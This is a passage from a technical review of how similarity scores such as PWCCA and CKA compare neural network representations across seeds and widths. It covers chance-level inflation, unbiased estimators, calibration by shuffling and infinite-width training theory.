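Morcos and colleagues offered two explanations for the width effect. One drew on *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), in which Frankle and Carbin trained networks, removed the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their original random values. The remaining subnetwork, which they called a winning ticket, was often no more than a tenth to a fifth of the original size, yet could train alone to about the same accuracy. Larger networks contain more possible subnetworks, so Morcos and colleagues reasoned that two large networks are more likely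 to contain the same winning ticket and therefore learn similar representations.

The width experiment does not test this reasoning. It did not involve removing weights or looking for tickets, and many other mechanisms would also make wide networks agree. The hypothesis is that a good subnetwork exists inside one network, which does not imply that the winning tickets of two networks compute the same features. A ticket also depends on its starting weights. When Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's connections but drew new random weights, it learned more slowly and less well. In one small network cut to 21% of its weights, the original ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the redrawn version.

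Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested more directly whether tickets carry over between seeds. They found a ticket in network A, then trained network B, from a different seed, with only the connections that the ticket kept. B performed poorly, but it did better when they first matched the neurons of fully trained versions of A and B by their activations and rearranged the ticket's connections to fit. The rearranged ticket beat the original at every width they tried, from the normal ResNet-20 to one 16 times as wide. It worked better in wider networks, where the neuron matching was also more accurate.

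This is some evidence that wide networks have corresponding tickets, as Morcos and colleagues supposed. But the method needed starting weights taken from early in training instead of random ones. Adnan and colleagues also found that networks trained with the rearranged ticket made more varied predictions than networks retrained from the original ticket and its starting weights. So two networks can share a ticket's pattern of connections and still learn noticeably different functions.

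The other explanation came from the theory of infinitely wide networks. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) proved that in an infinitely wide network with random weights, the weighted sum that each neuron receives is an independent draw from the same Gaussian process. Morcos and colleagues argued that if each neuron is such a draw, the CCA distance between two networks should go to zero as the number of neurons increases, because enough draws will span the same set of functions.

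This argument fits the experiment badly. The theorem is about random weights, but the distance fell mainly in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues also always compared 128 filters, which kept the number of draws constant. Two sets of 128 draws from one fixed process should be about equally far apart however many other neurons each layer contains. That would explain the nearly flat curve for untrained networks, but not the large drop after training. Infinite-width theory also makes predictions about feature kernels, which linear CKA tests more directly.

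### The sweep with linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks at each width. Each network had eight convolutional layers, all with the same number of filters. They computed linear CKA between networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, which avoids measuring agreement on images whose labels the networks have already learned. They compared every layer instead of only the last.

As the networks became wider, CKA between seeds approached 1. The early layers neared their maximum CKA at smaller widths than the later layers did. Because all the layers of a network had the same width, this difference must be due to their depth. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with individual neurons, where the first layer had far more close matches than the fourth.

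Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks of each width with the widest ones they had trained, and found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width. If a narrow network's representation were just the wide network's plus random noise that differed by seed, it should resemble the wide network more than it resembles another narrow network, since only one side of the comparison would be noisy. The opposite result suggests that narrow networks differ from wide ones in some consistent way. Width seems to change the representation that the seeds have in common as well as how much they vary around it.

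Kornblith and colleagues did not match networks of different widths for accuracy, so their sweep has the same problem as the 2018 one. But the two sweeps used different architectures, different images and scores with different weaknesses, so a fault in PWCCA alone is unlikely to have produced the trend.

A third sweep measured accuracy instead of a similarity score. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined the first part of one ResNet-20 to the last part of another through a layer that applies a linear map and a constant shift. They trained only this layer, a method known as stitching, so that the combined network would reproduce the second network's outputs. At normal width, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the second network alone, and its relative accuracy rose further as the networks became wider.

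Stitching shows directly that one network can use another's features, but it is very permissive. The connecting layer can stretch or discard directions, and training it on the task can produce a map that works without closely reproducing the second network's activations. When Csiszárik and colleagues instead fitted the map to reproduce those activations, accuracy collapsed at several layers. They also found that stitched networks with high accuracy could have different CKA values, so one network can use another's features without a high CKA.

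In smaller experiments, wider networks also differed less from one run to the next. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) trained small networks on artificial languages and estimated how strongly their representations reflected each item and the class it belonged to. At width 8, the item effect typically differed by 0.70 between two runs on the same language, and the class effect by 0.73. At width 32, the differences were 0.16 and 0.15. On synthetic data, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) also found greater similarity between wider networks.

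### Identifying corresponding layers

Kornblith and colleagues preferred CKA to PWCCA because of what they called a sanity check. If two networks have the same architecture but different seeds, each layer in the first should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the second. They ran this check on ten small convolutional networks, leaving out the output layer, and on the encoders of ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of layers that each score identified correctly. The Transformer figures are ranges because Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations at four points in each layer.

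| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |

PWCCA did no better than chance on the convolutional networks, since random guessing among nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. On the Transformers, it passed the test easily and beat linear CKA at three of the four points. One likely reason is that the Transformer's layers are all the same width, while the convolutional network's layers vary in size. A score that depends partly on layer size may then identify the wrong layer.

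A later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), fits this explanation. It tested whether 24 similarity scores rated nearby layers of a network as more alike than distant ones. For a ResNet-18, the correlation between similarity and closeness was 0.11 for PWCCA and 0.87 for CKA. For BERT, a language model whose layers have equal widths, it was 1.00 for PWCCA and 0.96 for CKA. No score did best on all six tests in the benchmark.

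The failed check does not overturn the 2018 result, because Morcos and colleagues compared only final layers with each other and never relied on PWCCA to choose between layers. A score could be useless for that purpose and still show that one group of networks agrees more than another. If the problem is sensitivity to layer size, the constant sample of 128 filters would have guarded against it. But because PWCCA cannot distinguish neighboring layers in a convolutional network, the fall in distance from 0.47 to 0.28 is better evidence for the direction of the width effect than for its size.

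Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a related weakness of PWCCA in BERT. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two models with different seeds was greater than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did not have this problem. The result is compatible with PWCCA passing the Transformer check, which only compares layers from different networks.

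Judging similarity measures this way is somewhat circular. Ding and colleagues started from the intuition that networks differing only in seed are similar, and marked down measures that gave a different result. If researchers choose CKA because it gives high values across seeds, those values are not independent evidence that networks trained from different seeds learn similar representations. The layer check of Kornblith and colleagues is less circular because it requires only that corresponding layers be more similar than other pairs, whatever the absolute level of similarity.

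### How much of a wide layer is shared

Kornblith and colleagues showed how heavily CKA favors the largest directions of variation by writing it in terms of the eigenvectors of the two feature kernels. These are a layer's main response patterns over the inputs, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how much of the layer's variation follows that pattern. If the first kernel has eigenvectors pᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, and the second has qⱼ and μⱼ, then

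CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨pᵢ, qⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

An eigenvalue is proportional to the square of a pattern's amplitude, and each term in the numerator multiplies two eigenvalues, one from each network. A pattern with a tenth of the amplitude in both networks therefore contributes one ten-thousandth as much. In the ten-neuron example above, where eight of the ten directions have nothing in common, the plain CCA average is 0.20, PWCCA is 0.71, and linear CKA is 0.9996.

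CKA can miss differences that affect accuracy. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, smallest first, and measured how much the representation changed. The change measured by CKA exceeded the normal difference between seeds only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used that layer to judge the sentiment of movie reviews had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). With PWCCA, the change exceeded the difference between seeds after about 55% of the directions were gone, when accuracy was still 75%.

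To see how many directions networks trained from two seeds share, Kornblith and colleagues multiplied each eigenvector of one network's kernel by the other network's kernel. If the networks share that direction, the product has nearly the same direction and length as the product with the first network's own kernel. This was true only of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In every layer, the shared subspace was much smaller than the layer. The earlier figure of about 10 shared dimensions in a last hidden layer of 64 neurons comes from this analysis.

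Those few dimensions may be enough for the task. Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different seeds and used SVCCA to find the directions on which the networks agreed best. Restricting a layer of 512 neurons to 25 of these directions, without retraining, kept nearly all of the network's accuracy. Keeping 100 well-chosen neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping the best 20 directions, so each direction was probably spread over at least five neurons on average.

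Two classifiers with 10 classes can also be expected to share about 10 dimensions, even if they reach their answers differently. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they stopped making errors on the training set. The last-layer activations of all the images in a class moved toward a single point, and the points for different classes moved toward being equally far apart. After centering, ten such points span nine dimensions. If two networks reached this state exactly, their centered kernels on the training images would be proportional and their CKA would be 1, because the labels alone determine the arrangement. Wider networks that came closer to this state would look more alike in the last layer, whatever their earlier features were.

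Labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The memorizing networks of Morcos and colleagues had almost no training error, yet their later hidden layers disagreed. In networks trained with correct labels, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately for the images of each class and got values similar to those for all images together, so the agreement extends to differences between images with the same label. But they did this for only one architecture at one width. They also did not repeat the eigenvector analysis across their width sweep, so it is unclear whether CKA approaches 1 because wider networks share more directions or because the directions they already share account for more of the variation.

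## Whether similarity scores rise with width for other reasons

Some similarity scores rise with the number of neurons even when two representations are unrelated. Part of the trend in a width sweep could therefore come from the score rather than from wider networks learning more similar representations. The size of this effect depends on the score, the number of inputs, and how researchers turn a layer into a matrix.

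### More neurons than inputs

Kornblith and colleagues prove that CCA and similar scores fail in layers with at least as many neurons as inputs. Let X and Y be two representations with n inputs and p neurons, where p is at least n and both matrices have rank n, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Adding p − n suitable rows to each gives invertible square matrices X⁺ and Y⁺. Then A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is invertible and XA = Y. A score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps must therefore give X and Y the same similarity to any third representation, even if X comes from a trained network and Y from a random number generator.

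Such scores become unreliable well before that point. After centering, response patterns over n inputs have n − 1 dimensions. Weighted sums of p random neurons span p of those dimensions, so by chance they explain, on average, p/(n − 1) of the variance in any unrelated pattern. This is the mean squared canonical correlation between two unrelated layers of p neurons. With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.10 for 100 neurons and 0.50 for 500.

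In the simulations of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the PWCCA similarity of unrelated random data rose toward its maximum once there were about as many neurons as inputs. SVCCA changed little with width, because it first reduced each layer to a small, fixed number of directions. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for their ResNets because the layers had more activations than there were test images.

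Morcos and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their PWCCA sweep because they sampled 128 filters at every width, so the similarity score expected by chance was the same for the narrowest and widest networks.

### The chance level of linear CKA

Linear CKA still distinguishes between representations when neurons outnumber inputs, but its chance level also rises with width. Suppose the entries of X and Y are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The numerator of CKA, ‖Y′X‖², is the sum of the squares of the p² entries of Y′X. Each entry is the sum of n independent products with mean zero and variance one, so its square averages n, and the total averages np².

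For the denominator, X′X has p diagonal entries, each the sum of n squared activations. The square of such a sum averages n² + 2n. The other p(p − 1) entries have squares that average n. Together they give np(n + p + 1), and Y′Y gives the same. Therefore

CKA ≈ np² / [np(n + p + 1)] = p / (n + p + 1)

This happens because the diagonal of each feature kernel grows faster with width than the other entries. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input's activations with themselves, which is always positive and grows in proportion to p. The other entries are inner products between the activations of different inputs. Here they are positive or negative at random, and their typical size grows only as √p. In a wide enough layer, both kernels are therefore close to multiples of the identity matrix, and CKA is high regardless of which inputs the networks treat as similar.

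The inflation also occurs when the networks do have something in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, for pairs of layers in which each neuron has one partially correlated counterpart, CKA goes to 1 as width increases, whatever the true level of agreement. If the correlation is 0.5, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. Extending the calculation above to this case gives the following values for 1,000 inputs.

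| Neurons per layer | CKA, unrelated layers | CKA, layers with a true value of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that wider networks converge, although the true agreement is the same in every row.

Real layers usually have a lower chance level than the formula gives, because their neurons are not independent. The chance level depends roughly on D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the layer's principal directions. D measures how many directions carry a substantial share of the variance. Replacing p with D gives a chance level of about D/(n + D). For example, a layer of 9,000 neurons whose variance is spread evenly over 20 directions has a chance level of only 0.02 with 1,000 inputs. So readers can't tell how inflated a published score is from the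 number of neurons alone.

### Unbiased CKA

The remedy follows from the cause: leave out the diagonal. The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, an estimate of a quantity called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and the denominator comes from the HSIC of each kernel with itself. The usual estimate is biased upward in small samples. An unbiased one starts from the uncentered kernels, sets their diagonals to zero to get K and L, and computes

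HSIC = [ tr(KL) + (1′K1)(1′L1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1′KL1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

where 1 is a column of ones and tr(KL) is the sum of one kernel's entries times the other's. The remaining terms center the kernels without bringing the diagonal back. Using this estimate throughout the CKA formula gives a score close to zero for unrelated representations of any width. It can come out slightly negative.

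*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares ordinary and unbiased CKA on matrices of random numbers. One matrix stayed at 1,024 inputs by 1,024 columns, while the other had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as columns were added, but unbiased CKA stayed at zero. An approximation the paper cites for layers of unequal width gives a rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71 for ordinary CKA.

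Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks with recordings of human brain activity. One set of recordings came from functional MRI scans of people looking at photographs, and the analysis used 720 images. Ordinary CKA gave high scores even when random numbers replaced the recordings. When they shuffled the real recordings, so that each image was paired with the response to a different image, the score fell only slightly. Unbiased CKA was zero for both the random and the shuffled data, and slightly positive for the MRI recordings in the correct order.

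### Inflation in the published sweeps

Kornblith and colleagues do not state which estimator they used for their width sweep or how they turned convolutional layers into matrices. Their paper gives the ordinary formula but mentions that an unbiased estimator exists. The choice of matrix could greatly affect the chance level. In a network with 64 channels, the first layer produces 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 activations per CIFAR-10 image. The chance level on the 10,000 test images would be 0.87 if each activation were an independent column, but 0.006 if each channel were first averaged over the image. Activations at neighboring positions are correlated, so the true figure for the first option would be well below 0.87.

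This uncertainty particularly affects their finding that CKA leveled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. The first layer covers 1,024 image positions, while the last convolutional layer covers 36. Without averaging, chance agreement alone would tend to make early layers level off first. The sweep therefore does not establish that depth is the cause, though it may be.

Chance agreement cannot easily explain some of Kornblith and colleagues' other results. For layers of unequal width, the approximate chance score is the geometric mean of the two layers' own chance levels, so a narrow network should score higher against a very wide network than against another narrow one. With 1,000 inputs, two layers of 100 neurons would score 0.09 by chance, while a layer of 100 would score 0.29 against a layer of 9,000. But they generally found that networks were most similar to others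 of the same width. If chance agreement determined the scores, the layer with the highest chance level would also be the best match for every layer of the other network. Yet CKA almost always picked out the corresponding layer in their small convolutional networks.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used the unbiased estimator when they varied the width and depth of ResNets. Storing every activation of a large network takes too much memory, so they computed HSIC on batches of 256 images and averaged it over ten passes through the test set before taking the ratio. Ordinary CKA would have been useless here, since its chance level with 10,000 independent activations and 256 images is 0.97. Networks of different sizes still had fairly similar representations in corresponding layers, except for a run of layers in the largest networks that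 differed from one network to the next. So the general finding of agreement doesn't depend on the biased estimator, but the claim that all layers approach perfect agreement looks less secure.

### Calibration with shuffled inputs

The unbiased formula applies only to CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a correction for any score. Shuffle the rows of Y, which breaks the link between the two networks' responses to each input but leaves each network's activations as they were. Compute the score, and repeat with about 200 different shuffles. Let τ be the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. If the real score is s and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

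(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. In the table above, the shuffled scores would cluster around the middle column. Using that column as τ turns every value in the last column back into about 0.25. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card, so cost is no reason to leave them out.

The method also shows that inflation grows with width in real networks. In two families of pretrained image transformers, τ for linear CKA rose steadily with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88). Models within each family differed in width but shared the same training data and objective, and the number of images was always 1,024.

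Calibration weakened evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge toward a common representation, even across images and text. In 204 pairings of an image model with a language model, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For unbiased CKA, it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Unbiased CKA has no width bias to remove, so its drop probably reflects an effect of depth. The researchers took the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs and therefore more chances for a high score.

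Calibration had much less effect on a score based on nearest neighbors, whose correlation with capability was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after. For each input, this score finds the ten closest inputs in each network and measures the fraction that appear in both sets. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors and n inputs, or about 0.01 here, and does not depend on width. A rise in this score is weaker evidence of convergence than a rise in CKA would be, because two networks can have the same nearest neighbors even when the distances between inputs differ. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise ranks neighbor overlap near the bottom of its criteria for agreement.

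These results don't directly apply to networks that differ only in seed. An image model and a language model agree weakly, so chance makes up much of their score. If two networks trained from different seeds have a CKA of 0.95, their calibrated score is still 0.90 even when τ is as high as 0.5.

### When a few inputs set the score

A few inputs can also change CKA a great deal. Two unrelated representations with 100 neurons each and 10,000 inputs have an ordinary CKA of about 0.01. If one input produces activations 50 times the usual size in both networks, CKA rises to about 0.81. If two representations are identical except that a different input's activations are multiplied by 50 in each, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.13, though the networks still agree exactly on the other 9,998 inputs. The unbiased estimator removes the first effect because it drops the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where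 each input is paired with itself. It would not help if several inputs had very large activations pointing in the same direction, because their inner products with one another lie off the diagonal.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that it is often easy to alter CKA without substantially changing what a network does. Murphy and colleagues note that one way is to shift the representations of a subset of inputs. This sensitivity also matters in ordinary training, because in some large networks a few dominant datapoints account for most of a layer's variance. Nguyen and colleagues point out that CKA then reduces to the squared cosine between the two networks' first principal components, so it can be low even if the representations otherwise match.

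Noise can also make similar representations score as dissimilar. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong, irrelevant noise in many dimensions to one of two identical representations. CKA then falls to the order of √(k/n) or less, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and n is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1 or less. A wide layer has many dimensions that can contain such noise, so a score can understate the agreement between wide networks as well as overstate it.

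### Testing scores against behavior

A similarity score that is not inflated by chance may still miss differences that matter. Ding and colleagues proposed a general test for this. They collected many representations, took the most accurate one on some task as a reference, and checked whether representations that scored as further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The measures they tested included the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

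How well the distance between two networks' representations predicted the difference in their accuracy depended on the task. For 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds and tested on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut, the rank correlation between distance and difference in accuracy was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. For 100 ResNets trained with different seeds and tested on corrupted images, it was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA, so these scores gave almost no indication of which networks would behave differently.

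CKA can miss changes in directions with little variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that when one principal component changes, the effect on CKA depends on the square of that component's variance, whereas the effect on a related score depends on the variance itself. In Ding and colleagues' deletion test on BERT, about 85% of the directions had to be removed before the Procrustes distance detected the change, compared with 97% for CKA. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that CKA detected the change only after 99% of the directions were removed, averaged over the first and last layers.

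### Controls for a width sweep

A study of width should include untrained networks at every width. Shuffling the inputs only tests whether two networks' representations are related at all. Representations from two untrained networks shown the same images are already related, because similar images tend to produce similar activations in both. Only similarity above that untrained baseline can be attributed to training. Morcos and colleagues included this control and found that similarity between untrained networks changed little with width. Kornblith and colleagues showed that trained and untrained networks have quite different representations, but they did not report results for untrained networks at each width they tested.

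Shuffling the inputs gives the chance level for the actual layers, images and score, without assuming how the activations are distributed. Neither sweep reports this baseline. The 2018 study partly makes up for this by sampling 128 filters at every width, but wider networks might still spread their variance over more directions within a sample of the same size.

Studies that use CKA should normally use an unbiased estimator, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Using more inputs also lowers the chance level and makes the score more stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on ImageNet subsets of different sizes and found that linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasizes small distances needed 30,000.

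These corrections remove agreement due to chance, but they cannot substitute for matching accuracy across widths, which neither sweep did. If wide networks agree more because they solve the task better, that agreement is real, and no calibration will remove it.

The last control is to apply several scores to the same networks, ideally including one for geometry, one for subspaces and one for individual neurons. The PWCCA and CKA sweeps provide only part of this comparison, because they also used different networks, images and layers. If CKA rises with width while the Procrustes distance stays the same, for example, the highest-variance directions in wider networks probably agree better across seeds, or carry more of the variance, while the lower-variance directions still depend on the seed.

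## What infinite-width theory predicts

Two wide networks can have similar feature kernels even before training. Infinite-width theory predicts how quickly this initial similarity increases with width, and it describes two training regimes. In the lazy regime, the hidden features barely change, so the kernels stay about as similar as they were at initialization. In the feature-learning regime, the features change substantially, but in the infinite-width limit every seed still produces the same kernel.

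### Agreement between untrained networks

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons. Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, and it responds to an input x with φ(wᵢ·x), where φ is the nonlinearity. The seed determines the starting weights, which are independent draws from the same distribution for every neuron. For two inputs x and z, the feature kernel divided by N is

K_N(x, z) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·z)

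This is an average of N independent random numbers. By the law of large numbers, it approaches a fixed value K(x, z) that is the same for every seed, with a typical error proportional to 1/√N. For example, if φ is a ReLU and wᵢ·x follows a standard normal distribution, the kernel entry for x with itself averages 0.50 and typically varies between seeds by 0.14 at width 64 and 0.035 at width 1,024.

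The effect on similarity scores is easiest to see with uncentered kernel alignment, which is linear CKA without the centering step. Write the kernels of two seeds as K + E₁ and K + E₂, where the errors E₁ and E₂ are independent and average zero. Suppose the squared size of each error is c²/N times that of K. The errors are unrelated, so they add nothing on average to the numerator of the score, which stays at ‖K‖². But they do make each kernel larger, and the denominator becomes ‖K‖²(1 + c²/N). The score is therefore about

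1 / (1 + c²/N)

A comparison between one of these networks and an infinitely wide one has only one noisy kernel, so the score is the square root of this. With c² = 50, the formulas give:

| Neurons | Two seeds of the same width | One seed and an infinitely wide network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These networks are untrained, so a width sweep with these results would not show that wider networks learn the same features, though it would look like strong evidence that they do.

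The constant c² depends on the inputs and the nonlinearity. If every neuron has about the same total activity over the inputs, c² is roughly D − 1, where D is the effective number of directions that carry the layer's variance, computed without centering. A c² of 50 therefore means that the activity is spread over about 51 directions. Centering can change c² a great deal. For a ReLU layer and n unrelated inputs, where n is large, c² is only about 9 without centering, because ReLU activations are never negative and their average dominates the kernel. With centering, c² is close to n, and the formula becomes N/(N + n), which is nearly the chance level of CKA for unrelated layers.

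According to the table, a narrow network should resemble a very wide one more than it resembles another narrow one. Kornblith and colleagues generally found the opposite in trained networks, so the average kernel must also change with width, which finite-width theory allows.

Errors accumulate in deeper networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, took the limit one layer at a time, so each layer's kernel had settled before they widened the next. In a real network every layer is finite, and each one passes on the error it received and adds a new random error of its own, as *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes. If the errors neither grew nor shrank between layers, the fourth of four layers with 1,024 neurons would have as much error as a single layer with 256, and with c² = 50 the score would be 0.84 instead of 0.95. Early layers would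 then approach perfect agreement at smaller widths than later ones, as Kornblith and colleagues reported.

### The lazy limit

What happens during training depends on how the network scales its output. Let the output be

f(x) = s Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

where s is the output scale. First set s = 1/√N. The outgoing weights start with random signs, so the sum is typically of size √N and the output is of ordinary size.

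The gradient for each neuron's incoming weights contains the factor s, so a training step moves each neuron by an amount proportional to 1/√N. With 100 times as many neurons, each one moves a tenth as far. The change in the output doesn't shrink with N, because the output scale multiplies each neuron's contribution by another 1/√N, and all N contributions push the output in the direction that reduces the loss. Yang and Hu (2020) show in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that the feature kernel then has the same infinite-width limit after any fixed number of training steps as it had before training.

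The neural tangent kernel describes how the output can change while the features stay fixed. For two inputs, it multiplies the derivatives of the two outputs with respect to each weight and adds up the products. It measures how much a training step on z changes the output for x. In the one-hidden-layer network it is

Θ(x, z) = K_N(x, z) + (x·z) (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·z)

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The first part is the feature kernel and comes from training the outgoing weights. The second comes from training the incoming weights, so the lower layer does contribute to learning even though no single neuron moves far.

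Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layers become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel becomes the same for every seed and stays constant during training. Their proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity and a limited total amount of training. To illustrate the result, they trained networks of widths 500 and 10,000 from ten seeds each. In the wider networks, the tangent kernel varied less across seeds and hardly changed over 200 training steps, while in the narrower networks it grew noticeably.

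With a constant tangent kernel and a squared-error loss, training is a form of kernel regression, a classical method that predicts a new output from the training outputs according to how similar the inputs are. After long training the network computes

f(x) = k(x) Θ⁻¹ y + [ f₀(x) − k(x) Θ⁻¹ y₀ ]

Here Θ contains the tangent kernel's values between training inputs, and k(x) contains its values between x and those inputs. The training targets are y, the network's starting outputs on the training inputs are y₀, and its starting output for x is f₀(x). The first term is the same for every seed, while the term in brackets depends on the seed and is zero only on the training inputs.

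For example, suppose there is one training input with target 1, and the tangent kernel is 1 between that input and itself and 0.5 between it and a test input. Before training, seed A's network outputs 0.4 on the training input and 0.6 on the test input, while seed B's outputs −0.2 and −0.5. After training, both output 1 on the training input, but on the test input A outputs 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.9 and B outputs −0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.1. Greater width does not remove this difference. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks of widths 50 and 1,000 on four points, the outputs varied between seeds by about the same amount at both widths.

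Two infinitely wide lazy networks have identical feature kernels but can still make different predictions. Their kernels agree because neither network has learned any features. Yang and Hu demonstrated this limitation with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language network assigns to words. Their feature-learning networks placed American cities and states in separate groups, while the embeddings from the lazy limit were essentially random. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that the lazy embeddings therefore had almost no accuracy on word analogies.

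### Laziness depends on output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width alone does not make a network lazy. A model trains lazily if the loss can fall a long way before the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights change much. For a squared-error loss, they measure this with

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²

where f₀ is the starting output, y the target, Df₀ the first derivatives with respect to the weights and D²f₀ the second derivatives. The model is lazy when κ is much less than 1. If f₀ is zero, multiplying the output by 100 multiplies both kinds of derivative by 100 and so divides κ by 100. The weights now need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same output. This works for almost any smooth model, including a narrow network.

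For a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and random starting weights, Chizat and colleagues proved that κ is at most of order 1/√N + 1/(Ns). If s = 1/√N, both terms shrink as N grows, so the network must become lazy. If s = 1/N, the second term stays at 1 at any width, so the bound no longer guarantees laziness. With 10,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 0.02 in the first case and 1.01 in the second.

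One experiment compared the two scales by training networks to imitate a fixed network with three hidden neurons. Test error rose with the number of neurons in the trained network when s = 1/√N, but stayed close to zero when s = 1/N.

Chizat and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with seven or eight times their usual number of channels, once normally and once with the output multiplied by ten million. The scaling made the networks fully lazy, so nearly every neuron was active on the same inputs after training as before.

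| Network | Test accuracy, normal training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Some of this gap reflects slow optimization, since the lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% accuracy on their training images. But the normally trained networks were clearly not lazy, even at these widths. Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with standard random weights eventually become lazy as their layers grow without bound, but claim that the wide networks that perform well are far from that limit.

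### The feature-learning limit

With s = 1/N, each neuron's gradient shrinks as 1/N. Multiplying the learning rate by N cancels this, so every neuron moves by an amount that doesn't depend on width. The network's starting output is an average of terms with random signs, so it goes to zero as the network widens. Theorists call this the mean-field limit, after a method in physics that replaces the individual influences on a particle with their average.

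The argument that seeds agree in this limit is simple for a squared-error loss. Each neuron moves in the direction that increases the average of

(y − f(x)) φ(wᵢ·x)

over the training data, or decreases it if the neuron's outgoing weight is negative. In effect, a neuron with a positive outgoing weight learns to respond more strongly to inputs for which the network's output is too low. The other neurons affect it only through the output f. With infinitely many neurons, f starts out the same for every seed, so a neuron with given starting weights follows the same path in every network. The starting weights also have the same distribution in every network. The distribution of neurons is therefore the same at every later time, and so is the kernel, which is an average over that distribution. Unlike in the lazy limit, the shared kernel depends on the training data.

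In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) give a small example of a changing kernel, using a linear network with one hidden layer trained on a single input with target y. They divide the network's output by a constant γ. A larger γ strengthens feature learning, which is the opposite effect to the large output scale of Chizat and colleagues. At infinite width, their equations imply that the tangent kernel starts at 2 for every seed and ends at 2√(1 + γ²y²). With y = 1, it ends at 2.01 for γ = 0.1, 2.83 for γ = 1 and 6.32 for γ = 3.

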